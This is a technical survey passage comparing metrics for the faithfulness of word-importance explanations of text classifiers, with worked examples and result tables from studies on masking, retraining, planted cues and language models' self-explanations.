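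Other measures test the importance scores themselves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, restate two of them in a common notation. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is

INFD(φ) = E[ ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ],

where φ is the list of importance scores, I is a randomly drawn change to the input, and E is the average over such draws. When the changes are deletions, φ·I is the sum of the importance scores of the deleted words. Infidelity therefore tests whether that sum predicts the fall in the classifier's score, and lower is better.

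Faithfulness correlation, from Umang Bhatt and colleagues (2020), makes a weaker demand. It is

FC(φ) = Corr( s(x) − s(x without S), Σ φ_j over the words j in S ),

taken over random sets S of a fixed size. The sums only have to rise and fall in line with the drops in score, and higher is better.

In the running example, the choice of deletions determines which of two attributions has the better infidelity. If the tester deletes only single words, the classifier's score never changes, so an attribution that gives every word zero has a perfect infidelity of 0. The exact Shapley values (2/3 for "good", 1/6 each for "not" and "bad") have a worse infidelity of 1/6. If the tester instead uses all seven possible deletions of active words equally often, the Shapley values do better, with an infidelity of about 0.10 compared with about 0.43 for the all-zero attribution.

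Faithfulness correlation is undefined for single-word deletions because the drops don't vary. For pairs of active words, it is 1 for both the Shapley values and LIME's coefficients from the three-word calculation (5/6, 1/3 and 1/3). Infidelity is higher for LIME (1/6) than for the Shapley values (1/18) because LIME's coefficients are too large.

### Real explanations against random ones

The many available measures often conflict. For example, Chan and colleagues compared four attributions of the same network for the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME's attribution last, but another metric, the fraction of words one must delete to change the label, ranked it first.

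Chan and colleagues proposed judging the metrics by how often they score a real attribution as more faithful than random numbers. They call this share diagnosticity:

D(F) = P( F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v ),

where F is the metric and u and v are two attributions of the same prediction. Since nobody knows which of two real attributions is more faithful, they took u from an explainer and filled v with random scores. The explainers were LIME, single-word deletion, and gradient methods including integrated gradients. They assumed that u would nearly always be the more faithful of the two, and proved that if this fails with a probability below ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

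They generated 8,000 such pairs for each combination of a classifier (a BERT encoder or a smaller convolutional network) and a dataset (film-review sentences, full film reviews or news). The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
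| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with score | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words needed to flip the label | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

To measure monotonicity, evaluators add the words back from least to most important and correlate their importance with the resulting scores. For the correlation metric, they delete each word separately and check whether deleting more important words results in lower scores.

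Some figures for the top-word test are near 10% because deleting one word rarely changes a label. The real and random attributions therefore usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure, so these figures don't mean that the test is worse than a coin flip. A tester whose language model returns only a label has the same problem.

Chan and colleagues recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their data support this mainly because these metrics require less computation. Sufficiency beats monotonicity by only about 0.3 percentage points for either network, but it needs 5 queries instead of 87. Even the best metric scored random numbers at least as highly as a real attribution in almost a quarter of the pairs.

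Random numbers are also an easy baseline to beat. A metric that can tell LIME from noise may still be unable to tell LIME from SHAP, which is what people comparing explainers want to know. Some of the agreement also arises because the metric and the explainer use similar methods. Single-word deletion measures a word's importance by deleting it and recording the fall in the classifier's score, so a metric that does much the same will tend to reward it. Chan and colleagues suggest repeating the test on a transparent classifier, such as a linear regression, whose correct attribution one can derive. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) addresses the same concern for explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. It replaces the random baseline with pairs of explanations, editing the model's stored knowledge so that one explanation in each pair is faithful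 and the other is not.

### Scores from different classifiers

Researchers also use these metrics to ask whether one classifier is easier to explain faithfully than another. Edin and colleagues show with two linear classifiers why this goes wrong. Each takes four features that are either present (1) or absent (0):

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With all four features present, f₁ and f₂ both output 1. In a linear classifier, the correct attribution for each feature is its coefficient times its value. Removing f₁'s features in the correct order lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, so the AOPC is 0.75. For f₂ the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so the AOPC is 0.90. The sufficiency versions, where lower is better, are 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂. Both attributions are perfect, and f₂ scores better on both measures only because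 it relies on fewer features.

Interactions between features also affect AOPC. Edin and colleagues compare two classifiers that add 0.7 for one pair of features and 0.3 for another. The "either" classifier adds each amount if at least one feature of the pair is present, and the "both" classifier adds it only if both are. The best possible order of removal for the "either" classifier has an AOPC of 0.6, which is lower than the 0.65 of the worst order for the "both" classifier. A tester who did not know these limits would prefer the worst explanation of the "both" classifier to the best explanation of the "either" classifier.

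Edin and colleagues found similar differences in real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa encoder trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT encoder trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa encoder and poor for the BERT encoder. Their remedy is to rescale each result between its own limits:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit),

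where the limits are the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal achieves for that classifier and text. Both linear classifiers then score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency. So does the order good, not, bad in the running example, since 2/3 is its upper limit and 1/3 its lower limit.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, and twelve words can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Edin and colleagues therefore also use beam search, which builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step. Keeping five was enough on four of their five datasets of longer texts, but news articles required keeping a thousand. With five, the search took about a minute for a text of a hundred words and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens on one graphics processor.

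Eight explainers were run on twelve classifiers to check how much normalisation changed the rankings. The table gives Kendall correlations between the rankings before and after normalisation, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Texts | Classifiers, comprehensiveness | Explainers, comprehensiveness | Classifiers, sufficiency | Explainers, sufficiency |
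|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| News (AG News) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation generally changes the ranking of classifiers far more than the ranking of explainers, most clearly for sufficiency on reviews and comprehensiveness on news. Sufficiency on sentence pairs is the one exception, and for comprehensiveness on film-review sentences the two rankings change by almost the same amount. Edin and colleagues conclude that someone ranking explainers on a single classifier can usually skip the extra computation, but caution that they tested too few tasks to rule out exceptions.

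Raw scores also exaggerate how well explainers do on long texts. Edin and colleagues suspect that classifiers rely on only a few words of a long text, so most removal steps have no effect and push all results towards the ideal. The running example fits this. AOPC lies between 1/3 and 2/3 if we count only the active words, but adding "the", "food" and "is" widens the range to 1/6 to 5/6. An explainer that merely ranks the inert words last will therefore look better as a text gets longer.

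Even after normalisation, some networks remained harder to explain. On longer Yelp reviews, the best explainer reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT encoder trained on film reviews and only 0.44 for a RoBERTa encoder trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues think the RoBERTa encoder may depend more on combinations of words, which most explainers handle badly, but they did not test this.

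They counted eleven studies from leading venues that compare raw AOPC across classifiers, and the practice continues. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a legal encoder on human-rights judgments with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. They kept the top 5% of tokens according to SHAP and masked the rest. Average sufficiency rose from 0.128 without the penalty to 0.170 with it, and it rose in all five training runs. They concluded that the penalty had made the explanations less faithful.

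The rise looks solid, but it may have another cause. If the penalised network spreads its reliance over more words, its sufficiency will get worse even if SHAP describes it just as accurately. El Kacemi and colleagues also report that keeping more words didn't help. As the share kept rose from the top 1% to the top 10%, sufficiency stayed at about 0.13 for the ordinary network and worsened from 0.160 to 0.180 for the penalised one. That is odd for a measure of how much the kept words support the label. It suggests that the masked remainder also affects the score, perhaps because masked texts look nothing like the training data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly concludes from other experiments that sufficiency captures the influence of the words outside the highlight and can give only relative information.

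A correction that needs less computation uses the text with every word masked as the baseline. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies it to court cases. This accounts for the score a classifier gives without any input words, but not for the number of words it relies on. Both of Edin and colleagues' linear classifiers score 0 on an empty input, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.90 would remain.

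### Opposite verdicts on one prediction

Normalisation makes one metric comparable across classifiers, but it doesn't show which metric to use. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight criteria and described each by which altered inputs it tries, what response it counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the responses. They sorted the criteria into three groups.

| Group | Criteria | What counts as faithful |
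|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation | Importance scores predict or track changes in the classifier's score |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness; AOPC; prediction gap on important features | Altering the identified features moves the score |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency; insertion AUC; prediction gap on unimportant features | The identified features keep the score high, or altering the others leaves it unchanged |

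The prediction gaps measure how much the score changes, in either direction, when random noise disturbs the features. Insertion AUC starts from a blank or blurred input, restores the features in order of importance and averages the score over the steps.

Shanklin and colleagues built a score over four features to prove that these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The score is 20 when all four features are present. Removing only feature 1 lowers it by 12, only feature 2 by 3, only feature 3 by 2, and only feature 4 by 1. They then compared three attributions, using the top two features of each as its highlight and measuring infidelity by removing one feature at a time.

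| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) matches every single-feature drop exactly, which gives it a perfect infidelity score, but it comes last on the other two criteria. Features 1 and 2 matter a lot when the others are present, but on their own they give a score of only 1. Dividing all the numbers by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking. The classifier in this example is also well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

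Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because the criteria test different statements about the classifier, not because of measurement errors. A highlight could mean that the label depends on the marked words or that those words are enough to produce it. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but one can't check its accuracy before settling what it means. They conclude that one must justify the choice of criterion by how people will use the explanation, including the rules that govern its use and the purpose it serves.

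Shanklin and colleagues consider the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history. Shanklin and colleagues think the notice's purpose clearly favours a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused credit instead of granting it and show applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' example used a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

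The guidance doesn't cover combinations of factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the two combined factors would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting any other single factor. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger the penalty. Correcting one then changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, just as deleting "good" changes nothing in the running example. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between the two methods.

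### Whether one metric could be best

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, take the opposite view, that the metrics have a common optimum despite their conflicts. They express ten metrics in one notation and prove that a single explanation is optimal on all ten if there is an attribution whose sums correlate as well as possible with the changes in score for every collection of removals. Their proof shows that, under this condition, whenever one set of features has at least as much total importance as another, removing it must change the score at least as much.

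Shanklin and colleagues' example breaks this condition. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score more than removing feature 3 (12 against 2), and removing feature 2 lowers it more than removing feature 4 (3 against 1), so features 1 and 2 must have more total importance than features 3 and 4. But removing features 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 14, while removing 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19. No attribution can satisfy both comparisons, so the theorem doesn't apply. The same can happen with any classifier in which the effect of one word depends on others, including neural networks.

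The theorem is still informative about classifiers without strong interactions. For a linear classifier with positive coefficients, removing a set of features lowers the score by exactly their total importance, so the metrics agree. Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce attributions that do well on these correlations. It had the best overall result on the ten metrics across 12 tasks with images, text and tables. This shows that one explainer can be a good compromise across many tests, but high scores are less surprising when the explainer was trained on those tests.

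Shanklin and colleagues' position therefore seems better when criteria test different things. A reviewer who wants to know which words to change after a website rejects their review needs a highlight with high comprehensiveness. A moderator who wants to know whether a marked phrase justifies the rejection by itself needs one with low sufficiency. In the running example, {good} would serve the moderator well but the reviewer badly, and averaging the two measures would hide this difference.

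Some metrics are still worse than others at testing the same thing. Comprehensiveness and the top-word flip both test dependence, and Chan and colleagues' results give a good reason to prefer comprehensiveness. A developer could also abuse the practice of tying the metric to the use by trying several criteria and then describing a use that suits whichever gave the best result. The argument for tying the metric to the use works only if the developer states the use before seeing the results.

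### Highlights that language models choose themselves

A language model that classifies a text can also list words to explain its label. This list is a highlight, so a tester can apply the same removal tests to it. But the model generates the list separately from the label, so the list isn't guaranteed to include the words that influenced the label.

Two comparisons with attribution methods reached different conclusions. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared highlights chosen by language models with highlights from attention weights and gradients. They masked the highlighted words and checked whether the label changed. They could tell the model exactly how many words to name, so that longer lists had no advantage. They found the models' own highlights less faithful than the attributions.

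Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested four open-weight models (Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral) on sentiment classification, detecting signs of forced labour in news articles, and checking claims about climate change. They found that the models' own highlights were faithful subsets of the text, while attribution methods tended to pick out structural and formatting tokens. A network may well depend on such tokens, so their presence alone doesn't make an attribution unfaithful.

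The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Brandl and Eberle used newer models and gradient methods designed for this type of network. They also evaluated faithfulness only on correct predictions, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues included errors. This matters because the models were weak on some tasks. Macro-F1 was 0.98 or higher on English film reviews, but between 0.25 and 0.79 on forced labour and at most 0.45 on climate claims. Leaving out the errors removes the cases where people most want an explanation. Including them creates a different problem, because a poor classifier may give almost every text the same label. Masking words can't change such a label, so every highlight looks unfaithful. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that low accuracy explains some of the inconclusive results in earlier work, and they fine-tuned their open models partly to avoid it.

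A strong classifier can also stay accurate after the words that support a label are removed. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 classify news articles and used a linear model to find the words that best supported each label. Accuracy was 84.8% with those words removed and 85.4% with random words removed. This small gap could mean that DeepSeek-R1 relied on other words or that the remaining text was enough, as when "good" is deleted but "not bad" remains. Low comprehensiveness alone therefore can't show whether a highlight is wrong or the text simply contains other evidence for the label.

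*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit explanations obtained by prompting a language model. The model may give different answers to the same prompt, and small changes in wording can alter both the label and the explanation. Asking for an explanation can also lower the model's accuracy. On this view, a tester should at least repeat each query. If an encoder's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after a deletion, the deletion must be the cause, because an encoder returns the same score for the same text every time. Part of the same fall could be noise if the score came from a language model.

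Some newer work checks whether a model's explanations agree with one another. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked language models to judge whether two database records describe the same thing, and to give both importance scores and counterfactual changes. For Claude 4.6, the two kinds of explanation agreed relatively well across different prompts. In most settings, agreement was lower for individual tokens than for whole fields of a record. However, agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model could describe the same made-up reasoning twice.

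A model can also be trained to give faithful highlights. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) deletes each word in turn and trains the model to name the word whose deletion affects the prediction most when asked to explain itself. This bases the explanation on the model's measured behaviour, but the training target has the same weakness as single-word deletion. As with SEDC, the procedure would provide no basis for choosing "good" over "the" in the running example.

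## Retraining, planted cues and other checks on faithfulness

Removal tests count a word as important if the classifier's score falls when the word is deleted. But the score may fall only because a text with gaps is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

Suppose a network agrees with f on every ordinary sentence but, because it was never trained on texts with masked words, happens to return 0 whenever three or more words are masked. For "The food is good, not bad", the highlight {the, food, is} then has a comprehensiveness of 1, the best possible, although those words have no effect in ordinary text. The highlight {good} still has a comprehensiveness of 0, and its sufficiency is now 1, the worst possible, because keeping only "good" means masking five words.

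Sara Hooker and colleagues, who worked on image classifiers, objected in 2019 that a tester can't tell whether a drop in the score comes from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak, because for a given trained network, replacing the words unambiguously caused the drop. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data. The network learned nothing about texts full of gaps, so its response to them depends largely on accidents such as the random weights it started with. Their example is a BERT encoder trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in training, so every importance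 score is a comparison with an essentially arbitrary number.

Hase and colleagues compared how much accuracy falls under different ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa encoders from ten random seeds on film-review sentences and on sentence pairs, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Replacing words with the mask token, or hiding them from the network's attention, reduced accuracy the least. For BERT on film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Averaging over plausible replacements from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, but this result is harder to interpret because a plausible replacement can change what a sentence means.

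Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, examined how masking affects comparisons between classifiers. They used a BERT and a RoBERTa encoder for each of four tasks and masked words in the order given by integrated gradients until the label changed. Their fidelity score, which doesn't involve surrogates, is 1 minus the average share of words masked before the label changes. A text whose label never changes is scored as if every word had been necessary.

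| Task | Macro-F1 (BERT, RoBERTa) | Fidelity (BERT, RoBERTa) | Label never changed (BERT, RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.910, 0.920 | 0.491, 0.455 | 35%, 35.5% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 0.903, 0.907 | 0.304, 0.118 | 9%, 86% |
| Toxic news-site comments (Civil Comments) | 0.836, 0.830 | 0.103, 0.050 | 88%, 94% |
| Tweets on climate change | 0.650, 0.746 | 0.678, 0.722 | 5.5%, 14% |

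The two encoders for Wikipedia comments are almost equally accurate, but one has more than twice the fidelity of the other. In 2021 Yoo and Qi took lower scores of this kind as a sign that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the metric penalises a network for keeping a label that usually should not change. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are not toxic, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it toxic.

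The metric can also penalise a good explanation. For the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking those three words lowered the positive score from 0.991 to 0.717, but masking two more raised it back to 0.948. The label never changed, so the explanation got the worst possible result.

Fidelity also varies erratically with training. Crothers and colleagues retrained the encoders on ordinary texts mixed with texts that attackers had altered to fool them. For BERT on Civil Comments, fidelity on ordinary comments rose from 0.103 to between 0.321 and 0.805, depending on the attack. For BERT on film reviews, it stayed between 0.454 and 0.499. They conclude that researchers can use masking to compare explanations of one network, but not to decide which of two networks is more interpretable. Normalising AOPC doesn't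 solve this problem, because the upper and lower limits used to normalise it also come from masked texts.

### Retraining without the highlighted words

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to train a new network on examples that already have parts removed. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to text. The tester runs an explainer on every text in the dataset, masks the 10% of words ranked most important in each, trains a new network on the result and records its accuracy. The tester repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on, then runs the whole series again with random words masked. If the explainer finds words that matter, networks trained without them should do worse than networks trained without random words.

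When the evidence in a text is redundant, a poor ROAR result doesn't show that the explainer is unfaithful. Suppose every positive review in a dataset contains both "good" and "not bad". The explainer correctly marks "good" and the tester masks it, but the retrained network learns to use "not bad" and loses no accuracy. Madsen and colleagues' recursive version runs the explainer again on each retrained network before masking more words. In this example, the explainer would mark "not" and "bad" in the next round, and masking them would lower accuracy. On an artificial problem with sixteen features, four of which carried the same information, the recursive version matched the ideal curve but ordinary ROAR did not.

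They summarise each explainer's result as a relative area between curves:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the explainer's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with every word masked).

An explainer whose first step already removed all useful information would score 100%, and one no better than random masking would score 0 or less. Madsen and colleagues tested four kinds of attribution on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Part of their results, in per cent, shows how much depends on the task and the network:

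| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Full film reviews | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Questions about artificial stories (bAbI-3) | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No explainer was best throughout. Integrated gradients did worse than a plain gradient on several datasets, despite taking about 50 times as much computation. The −27.9 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about −77 to −10, and part of it may come from a fault in the test that Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. If an explainer marks "bad" as evidence for the negative label, the tester masks it in negative reviews. "Bad" then remains mainly in positive reviews, and a new network trained on the masked reviews can learn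 to treat it as a sign of praise. Leakage can make an explainer look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

The larger problem is that the retrained networks differ from the network that needed explaining. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how faithful an explainer tends to be for a given type of network and task. Someone whose spam filter has just rejected an invoice learns only how faithful the explainer is, on average, for filters built the same way. The test also requires explaining every text and retraining the classifier in every round, which makes it impractical for slow explainers such as SHAP and for classifiers that need a lot of computation to retrain.

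### Training the classifier to expect gaps

A developer can avoid repeated retraining by training the classifier on texts with masked words from the start. Hase and colleagues add to each training batch a second copy of every text with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words left. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with masked words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word.

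Gap training changed the removal scores a great deal. On sentence pairs, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for the ordinary BERT encoders (11.9 against 20.0 percentage points, where lower is better) but worse sufficiency for the gap-trained ones (31.0 against 27.1). These are different networks, so the ranking could have changed for legitimate reasons, but results from a third method suggest that the strangeness of the fragments played a part. Hase and colleagues tried random highlights and kept whichever had the best sufficiency. This gave 15.4 for the gap-trained encoders and −1.5 for the ordinary ones, which means that the ordinary encoders were slightly more confident about the fragments than about the full texts. Hase and colleagues argue that good scores are easier to get on unfamiliar inputs, because some odd fragment will usually push the network's confidence to an extreme.

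Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons when both used about a thousand passes through the network. It wins because it checks its candidates against the metric, not because it is based on a theory of what makes a word important. A high score on a removal test may therefore show only that an explainer has been optimised for that test.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of ordinary accuracy, but training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

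They also tested whether the masked texts had become familiar to the networks. For each explainer, they compared the network's internal values on texts masked by that explainer with its values on randomly masked validation texts, and calculated how likely such differences were to arise by chance. Only the mask-trained networks passed consistently, except on a few datasets when every word was masked. Passing means only that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that the texts are familiar.

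With such a network, the tester can apply the recursive masking procedure without retraining. On film-review sentences, RACU was 40% for the plain gradient and 45% for integrated gradients when both ignored the sign of a word's influence. Integrated gradients with signs reached 106%, masking one word at a time reached 171%, and a search for the most damaging order of masking reached 187%. Scores can exceed 100% because an explainer that distinguishes evidence for a label from evidence against it can leave only the evidence against it, pushing the network to the wrong answer.

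The last two methods get high scores partly because they work much as the test does. The test is also valid only on mask-trained networks, so Madsen and colleagues can't show that mask-training made the explanations more faithful.

Mask-training is probably the best removal test for a developer who has yet to train a classifier, because the network tested is the one that goes into use. It doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing classifier or one they can reach only through a commercial interface. Mask-training would give them a different classifier, whose explanations might not hold for the original.

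### Cues planted in the training data

Another approach is to ensure that part of the right answer is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) investigated which explainers would help a developer find crude cues. Real classifiers rely on such cues. Earlier studies had found, for example, that BERT encoders trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

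Bastings and colleagues sampled texts from a dataset, inserted made-up words and set each label by those words alone. They added these texts to the original data, making it 20% larger. In the simplest version, one made-up word means label 0 and another means label 1. In a second version, these words count only if a third word is also present, and in another the label depends on the order of two words. For the versions with several words, they also put single made-up words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a made-up word alone would not mark a text as unusual.

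They then checked that the networks had learned the cue. On new texts whose labels only the cue could predict, networks trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data were right half the time. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

The tester scores an explainer by its precision, the share of the k planted words that appear among its top k, and by its rank, how far down its list one must go to find them all. If the two planted words come first and fourth, the precision is 1/2 and the rank is 4. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple cues, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT. The results depended heavily on small choices, such as the baseline for integrated gradients and whether the explainer used the probability or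 the raw number from which the network computes it.

Finding a planted cue is necessary for faithfulness, because an explainer that ranks ordinary words above the cue has misdescribed a network that demonstrably relies on it. It is not sufficient, because the explainer may still do badly on ordinary text, where the evidence is more mixed. Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider this the most valid of the earlier tests they reviewed, but they point out that a network may behave very differently on texts without the cue. The version in which the order of two words decides the label also reveals a general limit of highlights, since marking both words doesn't show that their order matters.

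### Sentences from different classes joined together

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, obtain a known answer without changing the classifier. They join two or four texts into a "mosaic", half of them from a target class and half from other classes, in random order. They use only texts that the classifier labels correctly on its own. Evidence for the target class should then lie in the target texts, and evidence against it in the others. The score is

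TextFocus = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN),

where TP is the total positive importance in the target texts and TN the total size of the negative importance in the others. FP and FN are the misplaced amounts, namely positive importance in the other texts and negative importance in the target texts. Each text's contribution is divided by its length, so that long texts don't dominate. Random importance scores would give about 0.5.

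Mariotti and colleagues tested six explainers on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Integrated gradients averaged 0.918 on film-review sentences, 0.830 on full reviews and 0.943 on tweets labelled with emotions. LIME averaged 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845. The other four, including the plain gradient, stayed close to 0.5. Giving the network random weights lowered the result for integrated gradients from 0.91 to 0.51, as it should if the test measures something the network has learned.

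The plain gradient's result on TextFocus was close to random, although gradients usually did better than chance in the masking tests. The likely reason is that TextFocus depends on the direction of each word's influence, while the masking tests used only the size of the gradient. A gradient can show fairly well which words matter without showing which label they support.

Words can also interact across the joined texts. f labels "Good soup, bad coffee" positive and "It was not warm" negative. The joined text contains "good", "not" and "bad", so the exact Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as in the running example. Because "not" comes from the negative text, TextFocus is 5/6. An attribution that gave all the credit to "good" would score 1, although it gives no credit to the pair that "not" now forms with "bad". Mariotti and colleagues looked for interactions by changing the order of the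 texts and found no significant effect, but reordering would have no effect on f either, because f ignores order.

They also note that a positive review may contain real criticism, which an explainer would be right to mark. A mosaic is also an unusual input for a classifier trained on single reviews, so the test replaces one kind of unfamiliar text with another. Like a planted cue, the test can give stronger evidence that an explainer is bad than that it is good.

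### Explanations that ought to change

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, start from small edits that fool a classifier. They replace words with near-synonyms, misspell words, or change details such as names and numbers until the label flips. Since the classifier now gives a different answer to almost the same text, they argue, its reasoning must have changed, and a faithful explanation should change too. They measure the change as

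d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2,

where τ is a rank correlation between the two lists of importance scores. Identical orders give 0, reversed orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0.5. For BERT on film-review sentences, with words replaced by near-synonyms, the results differ from comprehensiveness mainly for the gradient methods:

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Adversarial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
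| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Manna and Sett call the test necessary but not sufficient. It is not sufficient because an explainer that returned random numbers would average about 0.5. Integrated gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.58 in all their experiments.

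Sensitivity may not be necessary for faithfulness either. A linear classifier might add 3 for "good", subtract 2 for "slow" and 0.9 for "dear", and label a review positive if the total is above zero. In a review with all three words, replacing "dear" with "pricey", which subtracts 1.2, moves the total from 0.1 to −0.2 and flips the label. The correct importance scores for the positive label hardly change and their order stays the same, so a perfectly faithful attribution gets a sensitivity of 0.

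The same attribution gets a sensitivity of 1 if it always explains the label that the classifier predicts. When that label flips, every score changes sign and the order of the scores reverses, although each word affects the classifier much as before. This could explain part of the high sensitivity of explainers that use signs. It would also be consistent with the lower sensitivity of all explainers except the plain gradient on news articles, where the reversal is less complete because there are more than two labels.

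### Explanations that ought to stay the same

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They trained four kinds of encoder on four datasets, twice each, with new random weights for the layers on top of the pretrained encoder. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of texts. For texts on which they agreed, Zafar and colleagues took the top quarter of words from each explanation and divided the number of shared words by the number that appeared in either list. They repeated the comparison with an untrained version, which had random weights in the top layers. The average overlaps, in per cent, were:

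| Explainer | Two trained networks | Trained and untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 67 | 64 |
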